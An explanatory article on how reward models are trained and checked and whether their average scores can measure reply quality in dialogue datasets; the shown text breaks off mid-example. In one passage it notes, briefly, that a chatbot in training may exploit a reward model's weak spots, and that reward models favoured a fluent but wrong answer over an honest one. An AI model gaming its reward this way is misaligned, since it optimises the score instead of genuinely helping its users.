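# Reward-model scores as a measure of reply quality in dialogue datasets

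## How a reward model learns to score a reply

A reward model is a language model that takes a conversation and one reply to it and returns a number, the reward, that predicts how people would judge that reply. Chatbot developers use these models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies with higher scores. Researchers have also used reward models on existing data. They can score every reply in a dataset of human conversations and take the mean. Whether that mean measures the quality of the replies depends on how the reward model learned to score them.

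A dialogue dataset is a collection of conversations split into prompts and replies. The prompt is the whole conversation so far, and the reply is the turn that follows. Who wrote the replies varies between datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe OpenAssistant as crowd-sourced, with more than 10,000 conversation trees, and the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset as responses from online forums. About 40 paid contractors wrote the example answers used to train InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Many replies in these datasets were written by language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues between a human and an automated assistant, each ending in two alternative replies from a language model. An average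 reported for "human conversations" may therefore cover only text that no human wrote.

Most datasets are also divided into training replies, which the model learns from, and held-out replies, which researchers use for validation or testing to see how the model does on conversations that were not in its training data. The method of division matters because a purely random split could put one person's near-identical requests in both parts. The InstructGPT team split its prompts by user, so that nobody had prompts in both the training data and the validation or test data, and it capped each user at 200 prompts.

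### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts with annotators comparing two or more replies to the same prompt. Two replies and a label saying which is better make a preference pair. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators saw two replies and chose one of six grades, from the first being much better to the second being much better. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both replies as invalid. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues asked for three to five annotators per pair, dropped pairs where the annotators disagreed too much or their grades averaged out to no preference, and kept 7,118 pairs.

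People often disagree about which reply is better. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A usable rule for preferences has to allow for this disagreement, so it gives the probability that a person will prefer one reply over another.

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, which reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, the model builds an internal state (a long list of numbers), and an output layer uses that state to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Developers replace this layer with one that has a single output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model reads the prompt and reply together, and by the last token it has processed both. The new layer then computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal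 state at that token, though the result is meaningless until the model is trained to score replies.

What gives it a meaning is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, always positive, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r, with r free to be any number, turns the rule into a statement about scores:

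P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It gives 50% when the two scores are equal and climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

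loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))]

If a reward model scores two replies 1.2 and 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a predicted chance of about 69% that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply. The annotator only picks the better reply and never gives either one a number. If the annotator picks the higher-scoring reply, the loss is 0.37; if they pick the other, it is 1.17. Training then pushes the two scores in the direction of the annotator's choice, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Over thousands of pairs, most of the change in scores comes from choices the model had considered unlikely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) correctly describes this procedure as exactly logistic regression on reward differences.

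The way a reward model is trained on its pairs affects how far to trust its scores. The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine replies are far from independent, because each reply appears in eight of them. When the InstructGPT team shuffled such pairs into one dataset, a single pass through the data was enough to make the reward model overfit, meaning that it fit quirks of its training pairs and did worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step fixed the problem. Lambert reports that training for one pass over the data is common practice today, also to avoid overfitting.

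The rule is also a simplification, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three of its limitations. The rule does not allow for two equally good replies. It assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, which is not always true. It also reduces every quality to one number, so a safe but unhelpful reply can get the same score as a helpful but careless one. The guide adds that longer replies tend to score higher, regardless of their other qualities.

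The difference between two replies' scores determines the odds that an annotator picks the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.8, for example, means odds of roughly 2.2 to 1. The gap measures how reliably people from one particular pool would choose that reply, not how much better it is. A spelling slip that everybody notices can therefore produce a wider gap than a factual error that half the annotators miss.

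### What pairwise training leaves open

Every preference pair has a single prompt. This sounds like a technicality, but it puts a hard limit on what an average reward can mean. Write r(x, y) for the reward of reply y to prompt x, and make a second reward model by adding an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For any two replies A and B to the same prompt, the added amount drops out:

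r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so it is the same for both models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the same is true of everything else that compares replies to one prompt: rankings, the choice of the best among several samples, and pair accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher. The amount c(x), called the prompt offset, can be any function of the prompt. A model could add 5 to the score of every reply in a conversation about cooking and subtract 20 from the score of every reply in French without changing its training loss.

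Adding a constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt can change their mean a great deal without changing any predicted preference between them. Suppose a reward model gives two replies to a tax question 1.2 and 0.4, and two replies to a request for a poem −0.5 and −2.0. The tax replies average 0.8 and the poems −1.25. Adding 3 to the score of every reply to the poem request raises the poems' average to 1.75, above the tax replies' average, but the altered model still predicts every preference between replies to the same prompt exactly as the original did. No number of additional comparisons between replies to the same prompt could show which of the two models was right.

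This problem is minor in the textbook use of the Bradley-Terry model. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) treats a single pool of items, any of which can be compared with any other. This leaves only one constant undetermined, and a single convention, such as making all the scores sum to zero, fixes it. Preference data for chatbots is more like thousands of small pools, one per prompt, with no comparisons between them. Each pool has its own undetermined constant, so a single convention for the whole collection cannot fix them all.

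Developers could tolerate an arbitrary offset in the scores for each prompt because their main uses of the score do not depend on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences, and they also lead to the same optimal chatbot under reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. In practice, an offset can still make that training unstable, but it does not change which chatbot is optimal. A mean score over a dataset does depend on the offsets, because it combines scores from different prompts.

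In practice, the offsets that trained reward models give to prompts are not random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 replies from each of five chatbots to each of 4,000 prompts and scored them with three reward models, all trained on pairs. They then predicted a chatbot's mean reward on a prompt from the prompt alone, by applying a simple linear formula to a numerical summary of its text. The theory does not guarantee that this will work, because the mean reward is formally "not identified under the Bradley-Terry model", but it did. With one of the reward models, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation on prompts it had not been fitted to, depending on the chatbot, though only 19% to 34% for mathematics prompts alone.

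It is unclear why this happens. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two explanations, both of which they call speculation. Training sets have many prompts but only a few replies to each, which may bias the model towards one common scale because that is the easiest way to generalise. Or some kinds of reply, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a shared reference point.

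Predicting scores from the prompt does not show that they are comparable between prompts, because an offset that went up for coding questions and down for small talk would also be predictable. The paper's practical application does not show this either. It sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted reward, balanced against cost, which compares chatbots on one prompt at a time, so the offset cancels. Replies that people have rated across many prompts provide better evidence. In HelpSteer, a dataset of that kind, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the prompt-level part of the scores carries some information about quality, which pairwise training allows but does not guarantee.

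### Learning from ratings instead

A regression reward model has the same architecture but a different training target. Annotators rate each reply separately, as in HelpSteer2, where they rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, and training minimises the squared difference between the model's output and the rating. Unlike a pairwise loss, this loss penalises a constant offset in the scores of all replies to a prompt. Suppose two replies to the same prompt have ratings of 3 and 1, and the model gives them 4 and 2. The pairwise loss is the same as it would be for scores of 3 and 1, because the gap is the same, but the squared error is 1 for each reply instead of 0.

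Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss on a group of replies to one prompt into two parts. One measures errors in the predicted differences between replies. The other is the squared difference between the prompt's mean reward and its mean rating. In the example, the first part is zero and the whole loss comes from the wrong mean. Regression therefore pulls each prompt's mean reward towards its mean rating, which is the information needed for a dataset mean. That information is only as good as the raters. If they judge each reply against what they expect for that sort of question, a 3 on one prompt may not represent the same quality as a 3 on another.

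*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a reward model with a small squared error on individual replies also predicts preference probabilities accurately. The reverse does not hold, because the offset can make every individual score wrong even when the differences between scores are right.

Comparing replies in pairs can capture preferences that a five-point scale misses, because people can often rank two replies that they would rate the same. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each of two replies and then choose between them. When both replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

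Wang and colleagues used the same data to run what they describe as the first properly matched comparison of the two methods. Earlier comparisons used models trained on different prompts and replies as well as by different methods, so nobody could separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Wang and colleagues trained every model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using HelpSteer2's prompts and replies. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher.

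| Training method | RewardBench overall (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on the helpfulness rating | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five rated attributes | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |
| The same, with its weights extrapolated further in the same direction | 94.1 |

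The margin and scaled losses both use the strength of a preference, coded 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The margin loss subtracts this number from the score difference before applying the logistic function, so the loss for a "much better" pair becomes small only when the score difference is well above 3. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the number, as though "better" pairs appeared twice in the data and "much better" pairs three times. Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 models and, according to Lambert, dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

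Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a tie between the best regression model, at 93.0, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch, at 92.7, with a real gain from training with one method and then the other. The tie is convincing, but small differences between scores need some care because the team tried several learning rates and saved versions of each model and reported whichever scored highest on RewardBench itself. A separate run supports the gain from combining methods. When the team converted the old ratings into pairs and trained on those, the model scored 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the new preferences seem to have added something that the ratings lacked.

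The tie doesn't show whether either model's scores can be averaged over a dataset. RewardBench compares replies to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result. Two models can both reach 93% and still disagree completely about which prompts have good replies. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data, because a user can set an absolute threshold and keep everything above it. They advise using a Bradley-Terry model only to choose among replies to the same prompt.

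A recent variant, *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), gets its ratings from real chatbot conversations instead of annotators. A language model classified what each user wrote next, on a scale from outright rejection of the reply to explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded the unclear cases, which were the large majority of follow-up messages in their first sample, and kept 186,000 replies labelled from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the probabilities that the label exceeds 1, exceeds 2 and exceeds 3, and the reward is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

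They then tested whether scores can be compared across conversations, which pairwise training leaves open. On 948 replies from different conversations, they measured how often a well-received reply scored above a badly received one, and their model clearly beat several trained on pairs. The test labels came from the same kind of automatic classification as the training labels, which favours their model. Still, the result is in the direction one would expect from the algebra.

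### Zero and scale

Even apart from the prompt offsets, the average reward has no fixed meaning from one reward model to another. One reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss does not change when all scores rise or fall by the same amount, so the InstructGPT team had to choose a zero point. It added a constant to every score so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. A positive reward then meant a score above that average. The constant did not change the rankings, the gap between any two datasets, or the prompt offsets, because it was the same for every prompt.

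*Direct Preference Optimization* mentions earlier work that shifted the rewards to average zero over the dataset. The dataset's mean is then zero by construction and doesn't measure its quality. The paper also mentions using a human-written reply as a baseline. Subtracting the score of a human reply to the same prompt is a stronger correction, since it removes the prompt offset along with the arbitrary zero. But the result measures only how far a reply outscores that one human reply, and it would be zero for every item in a dataset made up of the human replies themselves.

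The scale of the scores is less arbitrary in theory. Doubling all the scores raises the gap in the worked pair from 0.8 to 1.6 and the prediction from 69% to 83%. If people actually choose that reply 69% of the time, the loss gets worse. The data therefore fix the scale to some degree, which depends on how much the annotators agreed, which version of the loss the developers used and how long they trained the model. If a model orders all its training pairs correctly, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread further apart, and the formula sets no limit on the spread.

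The best model from HelpSteer2-Preference started as a regression model trained to predict ratings between 0 and 4. After Bradley-Terry training and an extrapolation step, which may have stretched the scores further, its rewards on the RewardBench replies ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. A reply with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the preferred one in its pair as the rejected one, though someone who saw that score without context would probably think it was terrible.

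Regression models keep their outputs close to the range of the ratings, which makes a single score easier to interpret, but their scales also differ. HelpSteer2 rates helpfulness from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback (a dataset rated by GPT-4) uses a ten-point scale, and WildReward's scores run from 1 to 4 and represent chatbot users' reactions. The same replies could average 0.7 under a reward model with its zero at the contractors' level, −12 under the best HelpSteer2-Preference model, and 2.9 under a regression model trained on HelpSteer2.

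## How reward models are checked against human judgement

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The most common check on a reward model is its pair accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply people preferred. Researchers measure this on pairs that the model's developers kept out of training. Random guessing gets 50%. No model can reach 100%, because people disagree about many pairs, so researchers compare a model's accuracy with how often people agree.

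How often people agree on which reply is better varies from project to project. Agreement was about 73% among InstructGPT's contractors, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Because of such disagreement, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on reward models' accuracy on older test sets like Anthropic's at 60% to 70%.

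The highest accuracy a reward model can reach may exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, because the model can learn the majority view. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picks A matches a random person 80% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% would allow an accuracy of up to 84% if every pair divided people to the same degree, but only 73% if people were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

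Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Meta tested the helpfulness reward model behind its Llama 2 chatbots on held-out pairs for which labellers had recorded how strongly they preferred one reply. The model got 63.2% of pairs right overall, 80.7% when the labeller had called one reply significantly better, and 54.7% when the labeller saw a negligible difference or was unsure. The same model scored 80.0% on pairs of forum replies from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset. As Meta's chatbots improved, a growing share of its new pairs were close in quality, which can make a reward model appear to get worse.

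Bai and colleagues also found that reward-model accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both replies had high scores, partly because good replies are hard to tell apart and partly because the training data contained few of them. This is a concern for carefully curated datasets, where most replies are good.

High pair accuracy suggests only that, given two replies to one prompt, the model can usually pick the one that a person from a particular pool would choose, as long as the replies resemble those in the test.

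### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so a model can do well on them by learning the habits of one group of labellers. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as a common test for reward models. Each of its 2,985 prompts has one chosen and one rejected reply, and the rejected reply often has a fault that anyone can verify, such as a bug in a program. The best model in the first results scored 89.0%, and later models reached about 95%.

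Some of that rise may have come from test material leaking into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the second version of the training data for Skywork, a widely used open series of reward models, leaves out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased messages that people had sent to chatbots, and the team checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common chatbot evaluations. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct and three incorrect replies, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct reply highest.

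Comparing each correct reply with three incorrect ones instead of one lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%, which leaves more room to tell reward models apart. It also makes the test more like best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates n replies to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a reply correct | Leading model (%) |
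|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language-model judges both find it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the right answer, which the team verified by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a chatbot should not fulfil | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked and not a slightly different one | 98.4 |
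| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally valid answers | 81.2 |

The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1%. Large general-purpose chatbots acting as judges scored lower than this small specialised model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 79.5%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

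The Ties domain has a different scoring rule. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It gets further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. No other part of the benchmark takes the distances between scores into account, and even here only replies to the same prompt are compared.

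In more recent results, Skywork models score at or near the top, but their strengths are uneven. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a Skywork model with a language model that judges replies against written criteria. Over three benchmarks, Skywork averaged 90.3% and the language model 87.2%. On RewardBench 2, Skywork scored much higher on safety (96.7% to 72.4%) but much lower on precise instruction following (64.1% to 81.9%). Two judges with similar overall scores could therefore disagree about which of two datasets is better if one dataset consists mostly of sensitive requests and the other of detailed instructions.

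Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether differences in style and length distract a reward model from errors in content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a best result of 96.0%, for a Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs. That model scored 93.5% on the hardest pairs, where two older Skywork models scored 49.3% and 42.1%, worse than guessing. These results suggest that developers can largely train out a weakness once a benchmark exposes it, though researchers who score a dataset with an older model will still get scores with the old bias.

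### What benchmark scores predict

Developers want a benchmark score to predict how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues tested whether it does, first with best-of-n sampling. They had one chatbot write 16 replies to each prompt from seven standard tests, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. They then graded the replies that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests, although a high correlation is easier to achieve when models vary widely in quality, as these did.

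Reinforcement learning gave a weaker result. The team trained one chatbot separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a comparable version trained directly on preference pairs averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots that did about as well as that comparable version, so beyond a modest benchmark score, a higher one brought no further improvement.

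Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe rather than use the model itself, at least for reinforcement learning.

Across the same 17 reward models, scores on five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, had pairwise correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. Switching between these benchmarks would therefore have made little difference, and doing well on several of them is only slightly stronger evidence than doing well on one.

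### Whether models follow differing preferences

The benchmarks above treat one kind of reply as best for everybody, but a lawyer and a teenager asking about the same thing may need very different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such differences.

The benchmark is built from prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each best suited to a different one of the four replies. In one example, a short, highly formal reply goes with a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so every set of four replies has 12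 prompts. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets.

With this design, a reward model gains no advantage by always preferring the same styles. Each reply is correct for one of the four requests and incorrect for the other three, so a model that always ranked the four replies in the same order would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the correct reply 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested got about 70% of pairs right and picked the correct reply about 49% of the time. These models' scores do depend on what the user asked for, but their general preferences for some styles often outweigh the request.

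Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked the four replies in the same order for all three wordings of a request. A model can fail this test even if it usually picks the right reply, because a small change in wording may change the order of the other three.

The labels in RMGAP are less direct evidence of human preference than human votes would be, because language models wrote the requests and replies and did most of the quality control. People inspected a random 20% of the sets. The results still matter for dialogue datasets, because a reward model that favors detail may give a lower score to a terse reply that was exactly what the user wanted.

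### Training a chatbot with each reward model

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. In a separate experiment to see which of its measures predict real results, they trained a chatbot with each of nine reward models and asked people which chatbots they preferred.

All nine chatbots started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. This model wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of the nine reward models scored the replies. For each prompt, the team paired the reply a reward model scored highest, as the preferred reply, with another of the 16 drawn at random, as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of the chatbot on each reward model's set of pairs, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reinforcement learning step. Over six days in September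 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained chatbots.

The best of the nine chatbots reached an Arena score of 1216, against 1178 for the original, so it would win about 55% of head-to-head comparisons between them. Four of the nine showed no measurable improvement, scoring slightly below the original but within the margin of error, although all nine reward models were popular or high-scoring.

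For the benchmark, Frick and colleagues tested the reward models on 16,038 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had judged, and on questions with answers that a program could check. Accuracy on the human-judged pairs was the best predictor of the final vote. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, possibly because a chatbot in training can exploit any weak spot. Accuracy on the checkable questions predicted the vote less well, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the vote.

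These correlations come from only nine reward models, so Frick and colleagues' main figure of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures, so the best one is more likely to have looked good partly by luck. The negative result for RewardBench probably has a similar explanation. The team chose strong models from RewardBench's leaderboard, so the differences between their scores were small and may have reflected how closely developers had tuned them to the benchmark. Among Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, which varied more in quality, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human judgements.

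One of the measures that failed to predict the vote resembles a dataset average. The team used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 chatbots that had written the replies, then compared this ranking with the one from human votes. How closely the two rankings matched was almost unrelated to the quality of the chatbot the reward model later produced.

The rankings, however, were often accurate. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with users on only 66.6% of individual pairs, but its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs, because most of its mistakes cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. This is good evidence that researchers can combine many unreliable judgements from a reward model into a reliable result. It depends on the study design, though. Both replies in every pair answered the same prompt, so the prompt offsets could not affect the ranking.

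Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, now uses a reward model to generate provisional votes on a new chatbot's replies. The site updates the chatbot's score once enough people have voted.

### Calibration

Pair accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, but an average also depends on how much higher. If a reward model scores the two replies in one dataset 0 and 3, and the two replies in another dataset 1 each, the first dataset averages 1.5 and the second averages 1. Another reward model could rank all four replies in the same order, and so have the same pair accuracy on them, but give the best reply 1.5 instead of 3. The first dataset's average would then be 0.75, lower than the second's.

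A reward model is well calibrated if, for score differences of any size, people choose the higher-scoring reply as often as the difference predicts. For example, a difference of 0.8 predicts that they will choose it about 69% of the time.

Bai and colleagues checked the calibration of Anthropic's reward models on held-out pairs. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the score difference implied. The team could therefore translate a score difference into an expected rate of human preference. They also converted score differences into Elo points, the units of chess ratings, at about 174 points per unit of reward.

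Bai and colleagues trusted this result only for replies like those in the training data, and they found that calibration got worse at high scores. The models could also fail badly on unfamiliar text. In one test item, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits that it does not know, and the other gives a fluent explanation with several errors. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies and considered the honest one better, but the reward models scored the other much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the models were trained only on replies written by language models.

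Even when a reward model is well calibrated, the calibration applies to differences in score between replies to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues write that the scores on their own are "not directly meaningful", and in a test for gender bias they compared differences in scores instead.

One check compared scores across conversations. It used a few thousand conversations between people and a different chatbot, in which each of the chatbot's replies was already labelled harmful or not harmful. The harmful replies had significantly lower scores. This is encouraging, since both the conversations and the chatbot were new to the reward model. But harmful replies probably tend to follow more provocative messages, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reply on the score from that of the message before it.

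### Llama 2's pointwise claim

Meta made a stronger claim for the reward models behind Llama 2, that their scores could serve as a pointwise measure, meaningful for a single reply, even though the training had used pairs. It collected one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for safety, and had three annotators rate the quality of each answer on a seven-point scale. It then plotted the mean reward of the answers against their ratings and judged the two to be well aligned.

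For a fixed set of prompts, a higher mean reward is evidence of better replies. The annotators rated answers one at a time across many prompts, so their ratings contained information about how answers to different prompts compare, which pairwise training leaves out. The plot also uses means over groups of answers, as a dataset average does. Prompt offsets unrelated to quality add noise to individual scores, but most of that noise cancels in a mean over many prompts. If the offsets had been strongly negatively correlated with quality, the mean reward would not have risen with the ratings.

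During development, Meta tracked reward-model scores on fixed sets of prompts to choose between versions of its chatbot, then confirmed the major versions with human raters. It also used an absolute score threshold to detect unsafe replies. In the test, 89% of replies below the threshold were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe replies fell below it.

The safety results support the claim less strongly than the helpfulness plot does. Besides learning from pairs, the safety reward model had an additional training objective that taught it to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. Safe/unsafe labels apply to single replies, so the model had some of the pointwise information that ordinary pairwise training lacks.

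The plot also does not show what happens when the prompts change, and other results from Meta suggest that this matters. Meta collected its preference data in batches, and the later batches had lower median and maximum rewards even though the chatbots were improving. Meta attributed this to harder prompts in the later batches. Someone comparing two of these batches by average reward could have concluded that the chatbot was getting worse.

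The shape of the score distribution can also make averages misleading. Meta found that adding a margin to the loss pushed rewards towards two extremes, especially when the margin was large. The average of such scores mostly reflects how many replies fall in the upper group and is barely affected by differences within each group. Lambert and colleagues found that few of the reward models they examined had bell-shaped score distributions.

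The plot also does not give separate results for replies that people wrote. The same reward could correspond to a different level of quality for a casual forum post than for a chatbot's answer, and a single curve for all the replies would not show this difference.

A researcher who wants to compare two datasets by average reward could test for these problems by drawing Meta's curve for each dataset separately. Replies that people rate 5 out of 7 should have the same mean reward in both datasets. If they averaged 1.2 in one and 0.4 in the other, and the gap was the same at every other rating, the first dataset's average reward would be 0.8 higher even if people rated the two sets of replies equally. A reward model with this fault could still have high pair accuracy, lead RewardBench 2, produce a popular chatbot and be perfectly calibrated for replies to the same prompt, because none of those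 checks compares replies to different prompts.

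## What a gap between training and held-out averages can mean

When one reward model scores every reply in a dataset, the average for the training replies rarely equals the average for the held-out ones. Subtracting one average from the other removes the model's arbitrary zero point, so the gap is easier to interpret than either average alone. The gap still includes offsets that vary by prompt, because the two parts of the dataset contain different prompts.

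Suppose the human replies average 0.76 in the training part and 1.12 in the held-out part. Several causes could explain the gap, and each would leave different evidence in the data. The people in the held-out conversations may have written better replies, or the two parts may differ in their mix of prompts or in the length or style of their replies. The gap could also come from chance, or from the reward model having been trained on some of the replies.

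| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Better or worse replies | The gap remains among replies to similar prompts, under other reward models and in blind human ratings |
| Different mix of prompts | The gap shrinks or disappears within each type of prompt |
| Different length or style | The gap shrinks among replies of similar length and format, but may remain under other reward models with the same bias |
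| Chance | The gap is no more than about two standard errors, and a new sample would probably not reproduce it |
| Reward model trained on some of the replies | The gap disappears under a reward model that never saw the dataset |

Studies that report this comparison for human-written replies are hard to find. The closest is *RED* (2024), which introduces a way of spreading a reward over the tokens of a reply and reports mean rewards on training and test sets for language-model outputs. On Nectar, a collection of chat prompts, a model trained with standard reinforcement learning averaged 2.156 on the training set and 1.455 on the test set. A model trained with the new method averaged 3.345 and 3.475. If both models answered the same prompts, a difference in prompt offsets would have shifted both gaps by the same amount, so it cannot explain why the gaps differ (0.70 and −0.13). A more likely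 explanation is that the first model overfit to its training prompts. This cannot happen with human replies, because their writers were not trained against a reward model.

*ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train chatbots on dialogues of uneven quality, uses average reward to score datasets. Its averages for six dialogue datasets range from −0.33 to 3.00, but they compare whole datasets, not parts of the same dataset.

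### What a random split implies

If a program assigns conversations to the training and held-out sets at random, both sets have the same expected average reward. This holds whatever the reward model responds to, because random assignment favours neither set in quality, topic, length or style. A gap can then come only from chance or from something that happens after the split, such as training the reward model on one set. A gap much too large for chance therefore points to leakage, duplicates or a non-random split.

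Many official splits are not random. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. They found that the project's preference data had 47 different pairings of summary sources in the training set, such as one version of a model against another, and 241 in the validation set. A gap in average reward between the two sets could simply reflect who or what wrote the summaries. Other developers split by date or topic, and some dialogue datasets take their training and test replies from different sources.

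Duplicates are common in older dialogue datasets. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (2022) found that 23.15% of the test samples in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, were identical to training samples. In OpenSubtitles, a set of film subtitles, the figure was 34.49%. Removing the duplicates from OpenSubtitles lowered scores for word overlap with the reference replies from about 15 to 3.

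Replies that appear in both the training and held-out parts bring the two averages closer together, since identical text gets an identical score, and this can hide leakage. Suppose overfitting adds 0.30 to the score of every reply the reward model has trained on, and 34.49% of the held-out replies are copies of training replies. The held-out average then rises by about 0.10, which reduces the gap from 0.30 to about 0.20.

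Duplicate replies concentrated in either the training or the held-out part can create a gap between the two averages. If one stock reply appears 50 times among 500 held-out replies and scores 3 points below the average of the rest, it lowers the held-out average by 0.30 points. Removing duplicates from only one part can have the same effect.

### A constructed example of prompt mix

The averages of 0.76 and 1.12 come from an invented dataset with two types of prompt. In both the training and held-out parts, replies to casual prompts average 0.4 and replies to technical prompts average 1.6.

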